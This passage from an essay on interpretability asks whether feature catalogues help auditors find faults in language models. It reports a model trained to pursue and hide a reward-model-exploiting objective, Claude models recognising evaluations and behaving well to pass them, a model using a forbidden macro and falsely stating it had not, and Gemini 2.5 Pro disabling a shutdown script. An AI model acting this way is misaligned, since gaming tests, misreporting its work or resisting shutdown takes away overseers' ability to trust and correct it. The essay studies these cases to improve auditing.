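The predictable part of the error shrinks as dictionaries grow, as it would if it consisted partly of features they have not yet learned. But in the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size even when dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude, as long as the number of active latents was fixed. If this continues, no dictionary of this kind will explain everything, however large. Gao and colleagues found something similar in their own SAEs. Their formula for the error fit much better when it included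 a constant term, which does not shrink as the SAE grows. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise.

The unpredictable part of the error affects the model's output, so a catalogue cannot safely ignore it as noise. Engels and colleagues put each part of the error into the model separately, and both made its predictions worse in proportion to their size. When they trained new SAEs on the two parts, the one for the unpredictable part had a higher error and its latents were harder to interpret. This part may therefore contain few features of the kind that an SAE can list.

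Searching for better activations for each input, without changing the dictionary, only slightly reduced the unexplained part. Using the output of SAEs from earlier layers reduced it more, which suggests that some of what looks unexplained at one layer is easier to describe at the layer where the network first computes it.

A reviewer can at least measure the error on any input. If the error on a loan application were unusually large, the bank would know that the catalogue described that case poorly, even if it didn't know what was missing.

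### Dictionaries tested against a known answer

Nobody has a correct list of a real network's features, so researchers have built artificial data whose features they know. Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 random directions as features and combined about 20 at a time to make vectors of 100 numbers. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct number to activate. In one version of the test, all features were equally common. In the other, the most common feature appeared in about one in 16 examples and the rarest in about one in 300,000.

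| SAE type | Features found when all are equally common | Features found when frequencies vary |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7% to 9% |

A Matryoshka SAE is trained so that the first part of its dictionary can also reconstruct the data on its own. When the features varied in frequency, all four types of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance, although one type found roughly five times as many features as the others. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common, which agrees with what Templeton and colleagues saw in Claude.

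The test is harsh because 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions inevitably overlap heavily. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, which reduces the overlap. They also made the data more like language. Some features tend to appear together, and others form hierarchies, so that "golden retriever" could be active only when "dog" is. They recommend testing SAEs with just 4,096 latents, arguing that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features. At most a quarter of the features could then have their own latent.

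None of the five SAE types tested was perfect. Matryoshka SAEs learned the best latents despite reconstructing the data poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select latents one at a time to fit whatever remains unexplained, reconstructed the data better by using accidental overlap between directions, without learning the true features. A team that chose between these two types by variance explained would therefore get the worse catalogue.

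Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built their artificial data so that every feature is a direction, exactly as SAEs assume. Tests on such data can show that a method fails, but success would be much weaker evidence that the method works on a real network. The unpredictable error may be a sign that real networks represent some things in another form. If they do, coverage of a real network could be lower than in these tests.

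### Following features through the network

A list of features does not describe the circuits they form. Anthropic's most detailed attempt to trace these circuits is the attribution graph. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model at the time, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).

They first trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features across all layers. A cross-layer transcoder resembles an SAE but learns to imitate the output of the model's blocks of neurons instead of rebuilding an activation vector. For a given prompt, they ran the model with these features in place of the neurons and added error terms to correct what the features got wrong. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. Finally, they removed the weakest connections and grouped similar features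 by hand.

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The graph therefore describes a real step in the computation. It also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step account is incomplete.

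Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They chose the published examples from their successes, so a reviewer who picked a prompt for its importance should expect worse results than the examples suggest.

A study of how a language model writes rhyming poems shows how a gap in the catalogue can affect a conclusion about behaviour. In one poem, the model activated features for "rabbit" before it began the line that would end with that word. The researchers found features for a planned word in about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether the model wrote the other half without planning or whether the transcoder lacked features for the planned words.

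The graphs also leave out part of the computation by design. Attention layers control which earlier tokens the model takes information from, and the method copies these attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. As the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* explains, holding attention fixed makes the direct connections between two transcoder features linear, and therefore much easier to analyse. But it also leaves some important steps unexplained. If a loan application mentions both the applicant's country of birth and country of residence, the graph might show that the country of birth influenced the answer but not why the model attended to it.

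Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, described a way to explain attention in terms of features and add these explanations to the graphs. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) proposed another tracing method for the same question in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. Outside researchers can also try such methods on open models, because Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes SAEs for every layer of Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, along with cross-layer transcoders.

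Backup paths also cause gaps. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes some connections as OR gates, which typically link several paths that perform the same function. Removing one such path may have no effect, as with the legs unit of the pedestrian detector, so an analyst who tests the paths one at a time may leave them all out of the circuit. A graph also covers only one prompt, so it cannot show which routes the model would use for another.

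### Ordinary engineering documents have gaps too

One could object that this asks too much of feature catalogues, since engineers never document a machine completely either. The Mars Pathfinder team had an outdated drawing of its wiring harness, and no parts list records every flaw in the metal. Sharkey and colleagues describe the same three steps for understanding an engine, a piece of software or a neural network: divide it into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions. Each step can go wrong in all three cases.

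Engineers know how many parts a system has, even if the documents are wrong about what a part does. Someone who takes an engine apart can compare the pieces with the parts list and find any that are not on it. In software, every line is in a file, and measuring which lines the tests execute shows exactly which ones they miss. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, or even whether the question has a single answer, so a dictionary of features, unlike a list of neurons, cannot be checked against a known total. The measures used instead can disagree, as they did for Qwen, where the unexplained share was 0.04 per cent by one measure and 33 per cent by another.

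An incomplete catalogue can still be enough for a reviewer who needs only one feature. If the bank has found a latent for nationality and shown that raising it lowers the loan score, the latents missing from the catalogue do not weaken that finding. They do matter if the bank finds no such latent and wants to conclude that nationality does not affect the score.

A catalogue could at least report a failed search more precisely. Instead of "no feature for nationality", an entry might read: "No latent found for any of 190 nationalities in layer 6. This dictionary has an even chance of including a concept that appears once in 12 million tokens. Of the variance outside the dominant direction, it leaves 20 per cent unexplained." A reviewer could then see that the search would probably have found a latent for a common nationality, but might well have missed one for a nationality that the text rarely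 mentions.

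## Do feature records help reviewers find faults?

A feature record is worth the effort if it helps a reviewer find a fault they would have missed with only data and test results. The melanoma audit with SemanticLens and OpenAI's search for persona features both traced real misbehaviour to internal features, but neither had a second group try the same task without access to the features. The few studies that make such a comparison mostly use easier targets, such as a fault the researchers planted or a concept they could name in advance.

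### A planted objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams of researchers to find out what it was. The objective was to satisfy the supposed preferences of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Marks's group wrote documents about an invented Oxford paper that listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, and included these documents in the training text. Some were harmless, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and some were harmful, such as not advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

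Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, using methods that included SAE features, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, and failed. Access clearly helped, but it is unclear from the game how much the SAE features contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data.

Later work at Anthropic gave the same search to AI agents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training text left out the invented documents. The SAE may therefore have worked mainly as a way to search for incriminating text. The result also bears on a question that Templeton and colleagues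 left open. It suggests that a concept must appear in the SAE's own training text, not only in the model's, to get a usable latent.

### When the reviewer knows what to look for

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE latents could detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B better than an ordinary concept vector fitted to labelled examples. They expected latents to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that uses only a few interpretable latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

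The researchers trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. To make the task harder, they disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get round a model's refusals, and used different jailbreaks in training and testing. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for instance by asking the model only to repeat the text in capitals.

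The score was the probability that a method ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The concept vector scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompts and about 0.999 on new ones. The best single latent could not separate even the training examples well. A combination of about 20 latents could, but it did clearly worse than the concept vector on new prompts, where the researchers had expected it to do better. Training the SAE further on chats closed only about half the gap.

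The problem arose partly because the SAE lost relevant information. When the researchers fitted a concept vector to the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activation vectors, performance dropped by 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on new ones. A team that checked its dictionary only on familiar text would have missed nearly all of this loss.

The latents did expose one fault, which was in the data. One of the latents that best separated the two groups of prompts responded to question marks, and Smith and colleagues realised that only the harmless group contained questions. They corrected the data before comparing the methods. This correction also helped the concept vector, so the comparison somewhat understates the value of the latents. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods, such as reading the texts on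 which a concept vector scores highest, could detect such problems about as well. In an informal account, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they report that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

These results favour documenting features one requirement at a time, since a bank worried about nationality can fit a concept vector for it. A catalogue would be more useful to a bank that does not yet know what to worry about, but a test with a concept chosen in advance cannot measure this benefit.

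### Does changing the feature do what the label suggests?

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested whether methods could make a model bring a given concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. They used two sizes of Gemma 2 and took the concepts from the labels of SAE latents, 500 for each of four layers. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

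score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any rating is zero, the score is zero, so a method gets no credit for incoherent text about the right subject.

Asking for the concept in the prompt controlled the model best, followed by fine-tuning. SAE latents did worse than a direction computed by taking the average activation vector of texts with the concept and subtracting the average for texts without it. A reviewer wants to learn what a feature does rather than control the model, so the success of prompting matters little here. The weak result for latents matters more because the benchmark tested them on concepts from their own labels. Many of those labels probably describe what activates a latent rather than what it does, a mismatch that Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found.

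In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) give a partial rebuttal that supports this explanation. They replaced the machine-written labels with tags people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They scored how well each latent's activity predicted each tag, using a version of F1. They then discarded latents that showed little sign of affecting the output, kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs and tuned the steering strength for each. Steering with these latents came close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but still did worse than prompting.

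The procedure keeps only the best pairs, so its results show that a careful team can find latents with accurate effect fields, but they are weak evidence about a typical catalogue entry. A note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) proposes using a feature's connections to later parts of the network to predict whether the feature will steer behaviour. This could help a team choose which records to test.

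### What auditors have found before release

Developers also examine a model's internals before they release it, and describe some of this work in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, discusses one example. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction representing awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

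Subtracting a direction can also disturb other behaviour, so the rate in ordinary use may not be 8 per cent. Still, the figure showed that the original result was too good to trust. The auditors needed only one named direction with a measured effect, and SAEs did no better than this simple method.

For later models, Anthropic's auditors also used a method that has no list of features. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a new description for every activation vector. It consists of two language models, both of which begin as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser reads an activation vector and writes a short text about it. The reconstructor sees only the text and tries to produce the original vector. Training reduces

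loss = average of ‖**x** − *R*(*t*)‖²

where *t* is the text written for the activation vector **x**, and *R*(*t*) is the reconstructor's output. The loss has the same form as the reconstruction error of an SAE, with a few paragraphs of text in place of the list of active latents.

The reconstructor learns from its errors in the ordinary way, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards texts that lead to a smaller error. Unmodified copies produced nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began by training both on another Claude model's summaries of text. The reconstructions explained about 30 to 40 per cent of the variance after this stage and 60 to 80 per cent after the full training.

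The loss does not require the text to be true or even readable, so the two models could have developed a code in which words did not have their ordinary meanings. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### From a description to a fault in the data

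During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, NLAs helped find a fault that anyone could confirm without trusting the method. An early version of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions had mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

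They examined five conversations, in each of which the model switched to a different language. In all five, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. This suggested that the model was guessing the user's native language from weak clues, a habit it had learned in training. The researchers later found the cause in the training data, where some prompts had been translated into English but their answers were still in the original language.

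Fraser-Taliente and colleagues selected this case as an illustration, and no second team looked for the fault without the NLA. The descriptions gave the researchers a reason to search the data for answers in the wrong language, but someone who thought of that search without them could also have found the fault.

In another case from the same audit, the auditors used individually labelled features to check the NLA's descriptions. They gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and the model attended more strongly to its earlier answer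 than to the tool's.

Auditors particularly want to know what a model represents but does not write, and Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* also emphasises finding this. For example, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a task. It used one anyway and added a line of code stating that it had not. The NLA's descriptions referred to a grader whom this line might mislead, although the model had written nothing about a grader.

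The researchers searched more systematically for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests. In 10 of 16 evaluations, descriptions mentioned being tested in more than 5 per cent of conversations. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested in its answers. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations.

### The planted objective again

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the model with the hidden objective, in the most direct comparison so far between a feature dictionary and another tool. AI agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated it with different sets of tools. An agent succeeded if it showed that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases of reward models. The researchers trained the SAE and the NLA on general text that did not include the invented Oxford documents.

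| Training data that the agent could search | Adding the NLA | Adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the cause | No reliable gain |
| The text that included the invented documents | No gain, because searching already worked well | No reliable gain |
| All the training data | More wins | No reliable gain |

The SAE had features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of a reward model's bias, so an agent could document individual biases and still miss what connected them. The NLA helped agents connect a strange behaviour to its cause, but did not significantly increase the number of strange behaviours they found.

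Three facts limit what we can conclude from the NLA's success. It started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the invented documents. An NLA would also have this advantage in a real audit by the developer, but the SAE did not have it. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the old rules undervalued it. An NLA trained at a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models, so an auditor who chose the wrong layer could have missed the cause.

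NLAs also produce false claims. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one named a specific chronicle that the passage did not mention. The researchers found false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly the same throughout training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Reviewers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about the model's intentions that way.

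The method also takes a lot of computation. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token becomes impractical for conversations longer than about 10,000 tokens. On the blackmail evaluation, the researchers sampled 50 tokens per answer and detected test awareness less often than the model stated it openly.

### Reviewing without fixed identifiers

In an SAE's catalogue, latent 1,207 has the same direction and activation rule every time a reviewer uses it. An NLA has no equivalent fixed entries, and its verbaliser generates text partly at random, so two reviewers who apply it to the same activation vector will usually get different descriptions.

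| Task | With a latent | With new descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a reading | Recalculate its activation | Generate several descriptions and compare them |
| Measure errors | Precision and recall of one label | Ask a judge how many descriptions mention the concept |
| Test the effect | Set the activation to a stated value | Edit the text, rebuild the vector and add the difference |
| Link to a requirement | Link to the latent | Link to a test procedure |
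| Review a model update | Rerun the latent on stored prompts | Rerun the whole procedure, possibly with a new NLA |

The substitutes can work, but they are less exact. To test for evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model judge the descriptions, and it agreed with people on 97 per cent of 186 examples. But they recommend using the resulting rates only to compare conditions, because a rate of 20 per cent does not mean that the model being studied suspects a test 20 per cent of the time. To test an effect, they changed "rabbit" and related words to "mouse" and its equivalents in descriptions of a half-written poem, then added the difference between the two rebuilt vectors to the model. The rhyme changed as intended only about half the time.

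A reviewer also loses the ability to trace a description to part of the activation vector. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of recent work, objects to this loss and points out that a verbaliser may invent the thoughts that an auditor wants to monitor. With an SAE, anyone can at least recalculate why a latent was active. A bank that used an NLA could record the prompts, the layer, the NLA's version and the fact that none of 1,000 descriptions mentioned nationality. But it would still have no component to name in its requirement, and no list to show what else it had checked.

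Some newer methods produce no free text. The Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved in *Circuits Updates*, applies a single linear map at each layer and reads out tokens that indicate which concepts the model represents there. Because the tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, a reviewer could search every reading for the same token, but a concept without a suitable token would be harder to find.

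### Two laboratories change their priorities

Google DeepMind's team gave SAE research a lower priority after the poor results on harmful requests and similar results from other groups. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* extends this decision to the goal of completely reverse-engineering a network. The team now wants to judge its methods on tasks with measurable outcomes, and regrets spending much of 2024 improving reconstruction and sparsity without knowing what a given error meant in practice. It still considers SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but prefers to build a dataset for the purpose when it has something specific to study.

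The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including those that do not look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of mathematics problems, even after being told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

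This worked because the model wrote its reasoning down. Anthropic's team warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that such evidence may become less reliable, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. In the update, dated 3 December 2026, the team moves away from its long-term aim of breaking networks into interpretable components and explaining how they interact, and towards work likely to improve safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models and investigating misbehaviour. Lindsey reports that a complete account has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is more tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but does not consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

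Both laboratories still want to study the internals of their models, but neither now treats a complete catalogue of features as its main goal. Their researchers are the people best placed to judge what a complete catalogue would require and how useful it would likely be, so this is evidence against pursuing one, though not proof that it is impossible. DeepMind's team accepts that more ambitious work might succeed with time, and thinks part of the field should continue with basic science.

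Cammarata is more optimistic, because if a network's own neurons are legible, the weaknesses of SAEs are no reason to give up on complete documentation. He suggests that AI agents could run far more experiments on neurons and circuits than people could. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that recent breakthroughs put the larger goal within reach, but that researchers must move quickly because AI is advancing faster than their understanding of it.

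Others object to the way the new approach measures progress. One commenter on DeepMind's post argues that important discoveries seldom begin with a plan for using them, and doubts that Newton or Darwin could have justified their work with such a plan. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that research aimed at understanding has disadvantages that simpler methods avoid, so judging both on short-term tasks will favor the simpler methods.

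Fixed features may also reveal faults that descriptions in words miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, might be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it inside the network.

### The missing trial

Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial in which human reviewers looked for faults with and without a feature catalogue. The original auditing game used people, but the teams' access differed in too many ways for a controlled comparison. The later experiment varied the tools more carefully, but its auditors were AI agents and it studied only one faulty model.

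A better trial would use several models, some with planted faults and some without, and assign reviewers to them at random. Every reviewer would get the training data, the test results, the weights and the means to fit concept vectors. One group would get nothing more, a second would also get a catalogue, and a third could get the same catalogue with its labels shuffled, to test whether accurate descriptions help or any list of places to look is enough. The people who planted the faults should not make the catalogue, because they might include exactly the features needed to find those faults.

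The trial should count false alarms as well as faults found, since a catalogue with millions of labels gives reviewers many harmless features to suspect. It should also record the reviewers' time and the cost of producing the catalogue. Suppose reviewers find the fault half the time without the catalogue and three-quarters of the time with it. The trial would need about 58 independent reviews in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting a smaller improvement would take many more.
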